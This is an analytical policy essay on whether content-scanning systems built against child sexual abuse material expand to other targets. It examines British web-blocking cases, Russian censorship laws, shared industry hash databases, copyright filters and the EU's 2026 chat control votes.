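Supporters complain that critics discuss the possible expansion of scanning at length and leave out the benefit of scanning for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Levy and Robinson report that in 2021 UK police arrested or formally interviewed over 6,500 people and protected over 8,700 children because of industry reports. ECLAG says the amount of CSAM found and removed fell by 58% when Facebook stopped scanning in the EU for ten months in 2021. The IWF says 6.9 million reports were lost in a single year after Meta introduced end-to-end encryption on Messenger in December 2023.

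Such figures show that less scanning means less detection, but not how much more abuse takes place. Levy and Robinson admit that the available data cannot link individual reports to convictions or rescued children. Still, scanning clearly has some benefit, and a critic who ignores it has not answered the argument. Searches could also be limited to suspects, as the European Parliament wants, rather than stopped altogether.

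### Whether a vote is enough

When a legislature votes to add a new target, its members have a chance to refuse. But they may rely on the earlier decision instead of considering the new target separately, as the Swedish legislature did in 2007. Appeals to equal treatment encourage this, because they suggest that parliament settled the hard questions when it approved scanning for CSAM.

A parliament that copied the CSAM rules to cover intimate images of adults would be relying on a safeguard that does not exist for those images. A trained reviewer can usually tell from a picture that it is CSAM, but whether an intimate picture of an adult is abusive depends on consent, which the picture does not show. SCL's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2025) explains that the committee also wanted to cover "culturally intimate" material, such as a photograph of a Muslim woman without her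 hijab. StopNCII, a hashing service for adults, lets victims choose the images. Wright told the UK Parliament in oral evidence that victims create the hash themselves and that the picture never leaves their device. This protects victims well, but an auditor cannot inspect the pictures behind such a list, so the fourth step of Levy and Robinson's scheme would not work.

Legislators would give better evidence of a fresh decision by examining the error rate for the new target, asking who would control the list, and comparing scanning with less intrusive measures. The committee's inquiry did some of this by taking evidence on the new harm and giving a specific reason for changing the law. A bill that adds a word to an existing list of targets, with no separate assessment, would be function creep even if it passed unanimously.

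### Four questions on which the sides part

Most of the remaining disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. Have scanners' scopes in fact widened? ECLAG says that companies have used detection tools for over a decade with "no issue of misuse". Critics expect a record of repeated extensions. Any count has to separate open decisions from creep, and ask whether the extension would have happened without the first scanner.
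2. Do errors stay tolerable? Supporters usually cite the accuracy of hash matching for known images, backed by human review. Critics expect many more false accusations once scanning moves to new material, conversations, or harms that depend on context.
3. Can engineering fix the target? A published code can expose a change to a hash list. It is much less clear whether anything comparable can work for a classifier, or can stop a government from ordering a different list.
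4. Do legal limits hold? Supporters trust courts, expiry dates and independent authorities to refuse extensions. Critics think that these institutions will give way after an attack or a scandal, or that a foreign government will bypass them.

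## How earlier filters and hash databases were extended

Courts, legislatures and companies have all reused filters or databases built for one purpose, or close copies of them, for another. Britain's web-blocking orders are the best documented example, because the judges recorded how much weight they gave to the existence of a filter against child abuse images. In Russia, the legislature and prosecutors extended the filters. Hash databases grew mostly through company decisions that no public body reviewed. Some filters kept their original scope or were narrowed, but these cases attract less attention.

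### Cleanfeed and the Newzbin2 order

In 2004 BT, a large British internet provider, launched a system called Cleanfeed to block its customers' access to web pages showing child abuse images. Cleanfeed checked the web addresses customers requested, not the pictures, against a list supplied by the Internet Watch Foundation. It first checked whether a request was going to a server that hosted anything on the list. If so, it checked the exact address and blocked only the listed page, so other sites on the same server stayed available. As with a hash list, the people who chose the entries decided what the system was used for.

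BT knew that others might want to use the Cleanfeed system. In *Newzbin2*, a 2011 blog post, the Irish legal scholar TJ McIntyre quotes a BT director who told an industry body in 2004 that BT "would simply cancel the project" if the pressure to extend Cleanfeed became too great. The director also thought a copyright holder was unlikely to pick BT as the company to sue.

Six Hollywood studios chose BT to block Newzbin2, a piracy site that had moved abroad after the studios won a case against its predecessor. A film industry representative explained that BT was the largest provider and "already has the technology in place, through its Cleanfeed system". The studios relied on section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act. *NewzBin2* (Meale, 2011) describes them as finally using it successfully after years of fighting piracy. That power had been in the Act since 2003, a year before Cleanfeed,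 so the filter did not create it, but the filter did shape the studios' request. According to SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011), their draft order stated that BT would comply if it used Cleanfeed.

Mr Justice Arnold of the High Court granted the order on 28 July 2011. BT's existing use of Cleanfeed strengthened the studios' case on almost every practical point. When BT objected that the law did not make its obligations clear enough, the judge replied that the order merely required "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose". BT accepted that the block was feasible and did not argue that it would cost too much. It later estimated the initial cost at about £5,000, a figure the judge cited in October, according to ISPreview's *Court gives UK ISP BT 14 days to block the Newzbin2 piracy* (2011). BT had paid a six-figure sum for Cleanfeed, so the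 estimate for the first copyright block was at most about a twentieth of the system's price.

McIntyre calls this function creep and thinks it was inevitable once Cleanfeed had proved that blocking worked. The case is less clear by Koops's definition, because the judge considered the new purpose and could have refused it. He weighed the studios' property rights against the freedom of expression of BT and of the site's users, and called the order "narrow and targeted", in a passage reproduced in ISPreview's *Court ruling forces UK ISP BT to block piracy websites* (2011). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the case, he also rejected BT's argument that the order would amount to general monitoring, which EU law prohibited. But nobody decided, in 2004 or afterwards, whether a voluntary child-protection filter should be available to any litigant with a good claim.

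Parliament had debated copyright blocking separately. The Digital Economy Act 2010 let ministers set up a dedicated scheme, but Ofcom advised in May 2011 that it would not be effective, and on 3 August the government announced that it would not bring the scheme into force. Six days earlier, the studios had obtained the same kind of block from a court under the older power.

The detailed order of October 2011 also ended BT's plan to cancel Cleanfeed if the pressure grew. BT had asked for permission to shut the system down temporarily without going back to court, but according to Casemine's *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation & Ors v. British Telecommunications Plc*, it needed the studios' written consent or the court's permission to do so. The order covered every BT customer whose connection used Cleanfeed, "whether optionally or otherwise", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *BT given 14 days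 to block access to Newzbin2*. It also let the studios, as copyright owners, supply entries for this part of the filter by notifying BT of new addresses for the site without a further hearing.

The child-abuse list never changed, because the copyright addresses were on a second list used by the same filtering system. An auditor who compared the child-abuse list with the underlying images, as Levy and Robinson propose for hash lists, would therefore have found nothing wrong.

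### From copyright to trade marks

After 2011 the main British internet providers stopped opposing copyright blocking orders, and judges granted most of them without a hearing. In 2014 the Richemont group, which owns Cartier and Montblanc, asked for blocks on six websites selling counterfeit watches, pens and jewellery. No statute provided for blocking on trade mark grounds, so the court had to use its general power to grant injunctions.

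In *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors*, Arnold (2014) wrote that he had tried to approach the application afresh. He was worried that Richemont had already confirmed some 46,000 infringing websites and could not explain why it had chosen these six, none of which was very popular. He granted the order "after some hesitation" and added two safeguards that the copyright orders had lacked. Affected subscribers could ask the court to change the order, and it would lapse after a period provisionally set at two years unless the providers agreed to continue it or the court renewed it.

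However, the earlier filters again made the decision easier by lowering the cost of compliance. Arnold, who made the decision, observed that the providers "already have the requisite technology at their disposal" and had made much of the investment for other reasons, in particular the child-abuse list and parental controls. One more order therefore cost each of them relatively little. This reasoning is an example of Volokh's cost mechanism.

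The judgment also describes the filters of all five big providers, which allows a comparison that slippery-slope arguments usually lack.

| Provider | System for the child-abuse list | System for copyright orders by 2014 | Same system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | Cleanfeed, from 2004 | Cleanfeed, later with a second system that also ran parental controls | Yes |
| Virgin | Web Blocker 2, bought in 2011 | Web Blocker 2, after modification | Yes |
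| Sky | Mohawk, from 2006 | Hawkeye, which Sky developed in 2011 for these orders alone | No |
| TalkTalk | Detica, from 2006 | A system it had bought for parental controls | No |
| EE | A separate system that the judgment does not describe | Procera, supplied by BT | No |

All five providers had to block the same kinds of site, but only BT and Virgin reused their child-abuse filters to do it. Sky spent a six-figure sum on a new system, and TalkTalk used its child-abuse filter for nothing else. Keeping the two systems separate preserved the original filter's purpose, but Sky's and TalkTalk's customers were still subject to the new blocking. Cleanfeed made the test case easy for the studios to win, but by 2014 copyright blocking no longer depended on it. The studios might well have won against a provider without any filter, after a longer argument about feasibility and expense.

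The providers appealed over who should pay for blocking, and in 2018 they won. Sumption (2018), in *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another*, counted 17 further copyright injunctions since Newzbin2 and divided the cost of blocking into five parts. The providers did not object to paying for the hardware and software or for running the system, since they would need most of that anyway, for example to block child abuse images. They objected to paying to carry out and update each order, and to bearing losses if a block malfunctioned. The court held that rights-holders must pay these contested costs because the providers were legally innocent and the claimants sought the orders in their own commercial interest (UK Supreme Court, 2018, official summary).

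The ruling restored some of the deterrent to blocking that the existing filters had removed, because a rights-holder who has to pay for each block has a reason to request fewer. But the rights-holder pays only the extra cost of each block. Providers bought the expensive part, the filtering systems themselves, largely to protect children.

### Russia's register of banned sites

Russia's legislature adopted Federal Law 139-FZ in July 2012 as an amendment to its law on protecting children from harmful information. From 1 November that year, the communications regulator Roskomnadzor kept a national register of banned pages, which internet providers had to block. Agencies could list child sexual abuse material and information on making or using drugs or on methods of suicide without going to court, but other material needed a court decision. So the register served several purposes from the start,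 although its supporters defended it as a child-protection measure.

In December 2013 parliament passed another law, 398-FZ, which took effect on 1 February 2014. It allowed the Prosecutor General or a deputy to demand, without prior court approval, the immediate blocking of calls for riots, extremist activity or participation in unauthorised protests. The stated aim was public order. Formally the law created a new procedure rather than adding a category to the 2012 register, but it used the same regulator and the same obligation on providers to block what the regulator listed. In March 2014 the authorities blocked the opposition news sites Grani.ru and Kasparov.ru, the online magazine *Ezhednevny Zhurnal* and the blog of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights found, in *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia*, that blocking the two news sites and the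 magazine had violated freedom of expression.

Russia kept adding grounds for blocking online content. In 2019 the legislature added certain kinds of false information and insults to the state. In March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Prosecutor General's Office had Instagram blocked. From March 2024 the authorities could also block information promoting ways to get around the blocks. Since September 2025 people in Russia have faced fines for deliberately searching for material on the official list of extremist content, which extends the consequences from publishers to readers.

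Russia began blocking opposition media less than a year and a half after its register started, compared with the seven years between Cleanfeed and Newzbin2. Critics are right to cite the case as proof that a child-protection measure can precede political censorship on the same infrastructure, but it is weaker proof that the first caused the second. Russian courts were already ordering individual providers to block extremist sites before 2012, and the mass protests of 2011 and 2012 had given the government a strong motive to censor. The register probably made the later blocking faster and more uniform, but the government would very likely have built something similar without it.

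### From PhotoDNA to terrorism

With hash databases, companies made most of the decisions. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash, and Microsoft donated it to NCMEC in 2009 for finding copies of known CSAM. Facebook adopted it in 2011. In 2015 Microsoft began offering it as a free online service so that smaller companies could use it too.

Scanning was next extended to terrorist material. In 2016 Farid and the Counter Extremism Project, an American advocacy group, presented eGLYPH, a similar tool for extremist images, video and audio. That December, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of violent terrorist imagery and recruitment material that they had removed from their services. They said they were doing this because the same material kept moving between services. European governments had pressed them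 to do more after the attacks in Paris and Brussels, but no legislature had ordered the database. Each company decided for itself what to contribute and whether a match broke its own rules.

The companies copied the design of NCMEC's list but put terrorist images on a separate list with new curators, though some of the expertise came from the same people. The connection is looser than between Cleanfeed and Newzbin2, where the same system served both purposes. The case also shows that a guarantee about one list does little to prevent the creation of a second.

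In 2017 the companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which took over the database. At first the database focused on groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda, and the companies used the United Nations sanctions list to decide which groups counted. This left out most attackers who belonged to no listed group. In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook. Users altered and re-uploaded the recording so often that Facebook shared hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions. The forum then created a procedure for adding recordings that attackers make of their own violence, whatever their affiliation. In July 2021 it announced that the database, which had covered pictures and video, would also cover attackers' manifestos, terrorist publications in PDF and links to terrorist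 material.

The reason for each step was easy to understand, and the forum published its plans. The Christchurch recording was not a borderline case. But the companies did not have to consult anyone outside the industry before widening the database, and nobody outside could block the change. By Koops's test, the expansion is closer to function creep than the British orders are.

### Intimate images

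Hashing for intimate image abuse began with a 2017 trial, in which Facebook and Australia's eSafety Commissioner invited people who feared that someone would share their intimate pictures to send those pictures to Facebook. A member of staff checked the pictures, and the company stored a hash of them. The drawback was that victims had to show the images to a stranger. In December 2021 the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline worked with Facebook's parent company to launch StopNCII, which avoids this by hashing images on the victim's own device.

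In March 2024 Microsoft donated a version of PhotoDNA to StopNCII, and it then used StopNCII's hashes to remove matching pictures from Bing search results. Software created to detect CSAM now also serves victims of a different harm, though Microsoft made this decision openly. If "function creep" means every new target, it has to include this case, which makes the term less useful as a criticism.

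The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes. It also gave platforms that mainly host users' content a year to set up a removal procedure. Within 48 hours of a valid request, they must take the image down and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

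The act does not mention hash matching or require platforms to check all uploads in advance. However, a large platform can hardly look for identical copies by hand, so the duty to find them gives it a strong reason to use hashes. The House passed the act by 409 votes to 2, and the Senate passed it without a recorded objection. The act extended CSAM law openly, since Congress debated intimate images as a separate harm. Companies still decide which method to use and how widely to search for copies.

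### Copyright fingerprints

Copyright filters developed alongside the child-protection ones. YouTube introduced its fingerprinting system, now called Content ID, in 2007, while the media company Viacom was suing it. The system compares new uploads with recordings supplied by rights-holders, who decide whether to block a matching video, track its views or take its advertising income.

Some reuse of copyright-enforcement technology is documented. Reuters reported in June 2016 that YouTube and Facebook were quietly using automated systems based on it to remove Islamic State videos. The companies would not discuss the systems publicly, so it is unclear how much of Content ID, YouTube's copyright-matching system, was involved. Since October 2025 YouTube has also offered many of its creators a tool that searches for AI-made imitations of their faces. The company announced the tool openly and built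 it on Content ID, but comparing faces across videos is a new kind of detection, and creators must supply a picture of themselves and proof of identity to use it.

Outsiders can also exploit such a filter without changing its database. In 2021 a sheriff's deputy in Oakland, California, played a Taylor Swift song on his phone while activists filmed him, and told them this would keep the recording off YouTube. It did not, and the video spread widely. An audit of the database would miss this kind of repurposing, because every entry in it was legitimate.

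Copyright filtering also gained more legal force. A 2019 EU directive required large sharing platforms to use best efforts to keep out works that rights-holders had identified, which in practice usually meant using a filter. The EU's highest court upheld the rule in 2022, subject to safeguards for lawful uploads.

### Filters that were broad from the beginning

China's WeChat is the standard example of image matching for political censorship. In an essay against Apple's 2021 scanning plan, the American digital-rights group EFF cites research by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab showing that WeChat examines the images and files its users share and uses them to train its censorship system. Citizen Lab reported in 2020 that this included files sent between accounts registered outside China. WeChat did not censor those conversations, but it checked them for politically sensitive files and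 used what it found to censor users in China. WeChat thus extended its scanning from domestic users to foreign ones without notifying either group.

WeChat shows that a service can match images against a political list on a vast scale. Its political filtering did not grow out of a child-protection scheme, so it is not evidence of whether CSAM scanners tend to become political filters.

The same applies to two laws that EFF discusses. India's 2021 rules for online platforms required large services to try to detect certain material automatically, including material that the authorities had already held unlawful. The laws behind such findings cover public order and state security as well as decency. When United Nations experts objected, the Indian government emphasised the danger to children. An Indonesian regulation required services to keep out anything that broke any Indonesian law or caused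 "community anxiety". Both cases suggest that a government which wants broad filtering may legislate for it without first requiring narrow filtering. They are better evidence for this than for gradual expansion, although EFF describes both countries as already "down the slippery slope". In such countries p₀, the probability of the unwanted extension without a first scanner, is far from zero.

### Scopes that stayed put or shrank

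The Internet Watch Foundation is the clearest case of a body narrowing its scope. Besides child abuse images, its remit once included incitement to racial hatred and criminally obscene adult material, but only if either was hosted in the UK. It dropped racial hatred in 2011, after the police set up their own reporting site. In the foundation's *Annual and Charity Report* for that year, the incoming chair attributed its achievements to its "tight remit".

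Adult material stayed in the Internet Watch Foundation's remit for longer, until 2017. The foundation stated that the public had sent it 3,320 reports of allegedly obscene adult content in the previous year, but that it could not act on any of them because none of the content was hosted in Britain (Internet Watch Foundation, 2013). Ken Macdonald, a former Director of Public Prosecutions, then examined whether the foundation's work complied with human rights law. *Adult content takedowns need judicial ruling, says former public prosecutor* (Horten, 2014) reports that he thought it risky for a private body without in-house lawyers to make such fine legal judgements, and that he advised the foundation to consider restricting itself to child sexual abuse.

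The foundation showed real restraint in following an outside review. But the work it gave up had produced almost nothing, and had led only to removal requests to British hosts, never to entries on the blocking list. The police still pursued racial hatred. Over the same period, the foundation's remit grew in other directions. It added drawings and computer-generated images of child abuse hosted in the UK, which it called "an extension to our remit", according to a copy of its announcement on the anti-censorship site Melon Farmers. The government also asked it to search for abuse images instead of waiting for reports, which it began to do in 2014.

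The blocking list is stronger evidence than the remit. Successive governments wanted internet companies to restrict terrorist pages, and from 2010 a police unit compiled a list of such pages hosted abroad. The police list went to filters on public-sector networks but was not added to the foundation's list, even though the providers serving almost every British household already applied the foundation's list and adding the pages would have been simple.

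NCMEC's hash list also seems to have kept to its target. NCMEC hired an outside company to check more than half a million images and videos on the list, and in 2024 the company reported that 99.99% met the US legal definition of CSAM. Properly answering the critics would take a yearly independent check, and this was a single audit paid for by the list's owner. Still, it is evidence against the suspicion that the list had quietly filled up with other material after fifteen years.

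In 2009 the German Bundestag voted to make providers block child abuse sites, although more than 130,000 people had signed a petition warning of censorship. A new coalition told the police not to use the law, and parliament repealed it in 2011 in favour of having the material deleted at its source. The repeal shows that a legislature can change its mind before the infrastructure is in place. Because the filter never operated, it is not evidence that a working system can be kept from expanding.

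### The cases together

The table sorts the cases by the five directions in which scope can widen. The last column applies Koops's test for function creep.

| Case | Direction | Who decided | Fresh decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanfeed to copyright, 2011 | Target; legal force, as a voluntary filter became compulsory for this use | High Court | Largely, though not on reuse of the filter as such |
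| Copyright to trade marks, 2014 | Target | High Court | Yes, with new safeguards |
| Russian register to protest and extremism, 2014 | Target | Parliament, then prosecutors for each site | A vote, but no prior court review of blocks |
| Russian fines for searching, 2025 | Consequence | Parliament | A vote |
| CSAM hashing to terrorism, 2016 | Target, through a new database | Four companies | No public decision |
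| Terrorism database, 2019 and 2021 | Target; method, from images and video to documents and links | GIFCT | Published, but nobody outside could refuse |
| PhotoDNA to intimate images, 2024 | Target | Microsoft and StopNCII | Yes, by those running it |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Legal force | US Congress | Yes, on the harm; the method stayed open |
| Copyright fingerprints to extremist video, by 2016 | Target | Companies | No public decision |
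| Content ID to faces, 2025 | Target; method | YouTube | Announced by the company |
| EU copyright directive, 2019 | Legal force | EU legislature | Yes |
| WeChat and foreign accounts, by 2020 | Place | Tencent, WeChat's owner | No |
| Internet Watch Foundation, 2010 to 2014 | Target, to drawn and generated images; method, to active searching | The foundation, after a change in the law and a government request | Yes |
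| Internet Watch Foundation, 2011 and 2017 | Narrowed target | The foundation | Yes |
| British child-abuse blocking list and NCMEC's hash list | No new category of harm found | Their curators | Not applicable |
| German blocking law, 2011 | Repealed | Parliament | Yes |

The most common change by far is the addition of a new target, and in several cases this happened through a second list or a copied system while the original list stayed the same. Defenders who promise to protect the original list therefore address only one of the ways scanning can expand. The cases also complicate ECLAG's reliance on courts, because in Britain a court extended the Cleanfeed filter beyond child abuse images. The court gave reasons and set conditions, which is more than the companies offered, but it did not keep the filter limited to its original purpose.

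None of these extensions put a scanner on users' phones or into end-to-end encrypted messages, so their history is only an analogy for systems that would. The analogy is loose when the earlier filter only compared web addresses.

Researchers and campaigners also know about most of these cases because the systems expanded, while filters whose targets stay the same rarely prompt an article. Nobody has a complete list of filters, so the real share that expanded can't be calculated. In a hypothetical example, ten systems that widened their targets would be most of the total if only 12 had ever existed, but one in twenty if there had been 200. Expansions can also be undercounted, since an operator who changes a secret list does not announce it.

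Such a sample can show that extension happens in democracies as well as in authoritarian states, that it can take less than two years, and that an existing system lowers the cost of the next use. The British judgments are unusually strong evidence for the last point. The sample cannot give the probability that a new mandate will expand, or the difference p₁ − p₀ on which Volokh's condition depends. To estimate these, a researcher would have to take all the countries that considered a child-protection filter in some period, including those that rejected one, and count how many blocked piracy, extremism or protest within, say, ten years. The five British providers allow a small version of that comparison. Having a reusable child-abuse filter affected which provider was sued first and what compliance cost, but not which providers' customers ended up with the blocks.

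## The EU child abuse regulation and the scope of scanning

Courts and companies made most of the decisions that extended earlier filters. In the European Union, however, scanning private messages for child sexual abuse depends on a law with an expiry date, so legislators have had to decide several times whether it should continue. The EU is therefore a good test of whether public decisions keep scanning limited to its purpose. The European Commission proposes laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, must both agree to them. They settle most differences in trilogues, closed meetings between negotiators from all three institutions.

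### A temporary exemption and its renewals

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. Until 21 December 2020 it did not cover webmail or messaging apps, and some of these services scanned messages for child sexual abuse on their own initiative. A new definition in telecoms law then brought them under the directive, which left their scanning without a legal basis. In July 2021 the EU adopted Regulation 2021/1232, which let services scan voluntarily by suspending the relevant confidentiality rules until August 2024. Lawmakers meant the regulation to last until a permanent law replaced it.

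EU law allowed services to look for known abuse material, new material and grooming from the start, before anybody had proposed a permanent regime. The permitted scope therefore did not expand in the stages that critics expect, from listed images to unknown ones and then to text.

The permanent law was not ready in time, so in April 2024 the EU extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by another two years for the same reason. This time Parliament attached conditions, adopting amendments on 11 March 2026 by 458 votes to 103, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The amendments would have narrowed what services could look for and required judicial approval. The Council wanted the Commission's text unchanged, and the talks failed on 16 March, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional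 negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reports.

Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension altogether, with 228 votes in favour, 311 against and 92 abstentions, according to osna.fm's *EU Parliament Rejects Extension of "Chat Control" for Online Child Abuse*. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, a blog post with later updates, quotes Patrick Breyer's account that members refused the automated assessment of unknown content by a single vote that day. The exemption expired on 3 April.

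The legislature had thus declined to renew permission for scanning that was already under way, which critics of scanning mandates consider unlikely. The decision had less effect in practice. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, writes that several large technology companies kept scanning after April although it was now illegal, and links to a statement in which Google reaffirmed its commitment to child safety. An expiry date stops scanning only if the operator turns the scanner off or a regulator intervenes.

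The police had also come to rely on the reports. On the day of the rejection, Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern about the consequences for investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. Her concern was reasonable, since fewer reports mean fewer leads, but it also shows how a temporary permission becomes harder to end the longer it lasts.

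### How the exemption came back

On 2 July 2026 the Council adopted a text restoring the exemption until April 2028 and sent it to Parliament for a second reading. *The Chat Control 1.0 saga*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations that oppose the scanning, blames Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, for suggesting that governments disregard Parliament's earlier vote.

The second reading reversed the default outcome. In April the exemption had lapsed because the two sides had not agreed on an extension. In July the Council's text would pass unless an absolute majority of all members rejected or amended it, a threshold the European Parliament's press release *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) puts at 360 votes. Members who stayed away therefore helped the exemption as much as those who voted for it. CyberInsider reports that on 8 July Parliament also agreed to an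 urgent procedure, which skipped the committee stage and brought the decisive vote forward to the next day.

| Vote on 9 July 2026 | For | Against | Abstentions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the Council's text | 314 | 276 | 17 | Failed, 46 votes short of 360 |
| Reject the text after amendment | 276 | 286 | 30 | Failed |

Between these two votes, Parliament amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The amendment also needed 360 votes, so it had much broader support than the attempt to reject the whole law. Opponents call the procedure a trick, and it did let the unamended text survive even though 38 more members voted to reject it than to keep it. They less often mention that once encrypted messages were excluded, the second vote to reject the exemption did not win even a simple majority.

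The Council accepted the amendments on 23 July, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 entered into force on 31 July, just under four months after the exemption ended. By Koops's test, Parliament made a fresh decision about encryption, but this is harder to say about the rest of the law. The July text lacked the narrower search and the judicial approval that Parliament had demanded in March, and members had one day between the urgency vote and the final vote.

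### What the 2026 exemption allows

The regulation still covers known material, new material and grooming. Several conditions in Parliament's version, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), are meant to limit function creep. Services may scan only to detect, report and remove child sexual abuse, and they may not scan audio. Software that checks text may look only for patterns that suggest abuse and must be unable to deduce what a message is about, which is hard for a modern language model to satisfy. Before using a new technology, a service must consult its data protection authority.

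Other conditions limit what happens after a match. A person must confirm new material or suspected grooming before the service reports it, but the service can report a match with known material without this check. Services may keep the data for no more than 12 months, and may hold it for police requests only if the requests concern child sexual abuse offences. Police would need another legal basis to obtain it for a drugs case.

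The encryption clause excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Without the words "will be", the clause might have left room for client-side scanning, which takes place before a message is encrypted. France approved the regulation so that reports could resume, but complained in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) that the wording was "very broad". It also argued that lawmakers should have waited for the conclusions of an expert group on encryption, which were due in November.

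The regulation's timetable has a weakness, because the Commission could propose renewing the exemption before its evaluation is due. The Commission must report on how the exemption works, including its proportionality and the error rates, within 18 months of the regulation's entry into force, which means by the end of January 2028. The exemption expires on 3 April 2028. The Commission proposed extending the previous exemption three and a half months before it was due to expire, and on the same schedule it would propose the next renewal in December 2027.

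One recital (an explanatory paragraph before the legal rules) accepts that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users. It adds that earlier scanning, before the confidentiality rules covered these services, does not by itself justify the interference. In the talks on the permanent law, however, current practice has become a benchmark. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reports that the Council does not want the new law to lead to fewer detected items than voluntary scanning does now. This is a small example of Volokh's point that a first measure changes how people judge the next one.

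### From compulsory orders to permanent permission

The Commission proposed the permanent law in May 2022. Under the proposal, a court or an independent administrative authority would issue detection orders, which could cover all of a service's users and require scanning for known material, new material and grooming. An order could last up to 24 months for images and videos, and up to 12 months for grooming. Encrypted services were not exempt, so they would have had to scan on users' devices. Services would send their reports to a new EU Centre, which would discard obviously unfounded ones and pass the rest to the police.

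Parliament adopted its position in November 2023. It kept compulsory orders but wanted them only as a last resort, for a limited time, with a judge's approval and against suspects. It excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. EDRi's *Chat Control is in the final stretch* (2026) counts seven countries in a row that failed to unite the governments in the Council before Denmark managed it in late 2025. The Council's mandate of 26 November 2025 dropped the compulsory orders and made the voluntary exemption permanent.

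| Direction | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 and later demands | Council, November 2025 | Exemption in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Child sexual abuse | Child sexual abuse | Child sexual abuse | Child sexual abuse |
| Method | Known material, new material, grooming | In 2026, known material only | Known material, new material, grooming | Known material, new material, grooming |
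| Place | Stored files and private messages, encrypted or not | Suspects' content, without end-to-end encrypted messages | Private messages, with no duty to scan encrypted ones | Private messages, without end-to-end encrypted ones |
| Consequence | Report to the EU Centre, then to the police | Report to the EU Centre, then to the police | Report to the EU Centre, then to the police | Report to the police or a child-protection body; the service may also close the account |
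| Legal force and duration | Orders, in a permanent law | Orders approved by a judge, in a permanent law | Permission, in a permanent law | Permission until 3 April 2028 |

None of these texts changes the target of the 2021 exemption. The Commission's proposal would have extended scanning to encrypted services and made it compulsory, but both Parliament and the governments refused to require client-side scanning. The exemption's duration has grown, however. It was supposed to last three years but will have covered almost seven by April 2028, apart from the gap in 2026, and the Council wants to remove the end date.

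A permanent permission would not be function creep if Parliament openly agreed to it, but it would remove the expiry date, the only feature that forced legislators to reconsider. The encryption exclusion exists only because the exemption expired and governments needed Parliament to restore it.

Some critics think the Council's permission would also work like an order. Tsai quotes an article by Ken Macon, who argues that the mandate rewards or penalises services according to whether they scan "voluntarily". The concern is plausible because the mandate also obliges services to reduce the risk of abuse, which can favour scanning without requiring it. The Council also asks the Commission to examine later whether detection obligations are necessary. That would reopen the question of compulsion in public, with a new proposal and a new vote, as Koops's test requires.

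Compulsory client-side scanning could also return through a different law. The Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position* welcomes Parliament and the Council's refusal to require it, but warns that the Commission has long favoured the technology and is preparing a "Technology Roadmap" on encryption.

### Searching everyone or only suspects

Parliament's negotiators want searches of private messages to target particular users, require a judge's approval and cover only known material. Markéta Gregorová, the Czech member who negotiates for the Greens, says Parliament is so firm because any text that allows mass surveillance is unlawful and would fail in court (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). According to Meister, the Council's own legal service called an earlier plan to scan communications without suspicion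 unlawful, and it objected to the 2026 compromise because that still involved a general search of private communications. It did not object to voluntary scanning of public content. Whether courts would agree depends on EU case law about general monitoring.

The German Bar Association sides with Parliament. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that its president, Stefan von Raumer, argues that mass surveillance without suspicion is still incompatible with the rule of law when companies carry it out voluntarily. The companies make that choice for the people whose messages they search.

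Supporters of general scanning answer that a search of suspects finds mainly people the police already know about. Governments also doubt that targeted orders would be practical. According to Meister, they think the police can instead request a suspect's data from the service and examine it themselves. This is the best argument against Parliament's model, because it implies that the new orders would add little.

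Suppose a hypothetical service has 10 million users, 1,000 of whom share known material. The police already suspect 50 of these. Orders against suspects can find at most those 50. A general scan that catches half of the offenders finds 500, but it also examines the messages of 9,999,000 people who have shared nothing illegal. If someone later adds a second target, the general scan can look for it in all 10 million accounts at once. The orders would allow that search in only 50 accounts, and a judge would have to approve each new search. In this example, Parliament's model misses most of the offenders that a general scan would find, but it avoids almost all of the danger of function creep.

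Other arguments for general scanning rest on weaker evidence. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises what governments told one another in November. Spain's representative mentioned more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organisations had found on TikTok. The videos were presumably public, since outside organisations could find them, and the negotiators hardly disagree about scanning public content. The Commission's representative argued, more relevantly, that legal uncertainty keeps some services from scanning at scale across the EU. A permanent rule would remove this uncertainty, but so would a narrower rule or a clear prohibition. The Commission's own review of the results of voluntary scanning did not settle whether the scanning was proportionate.

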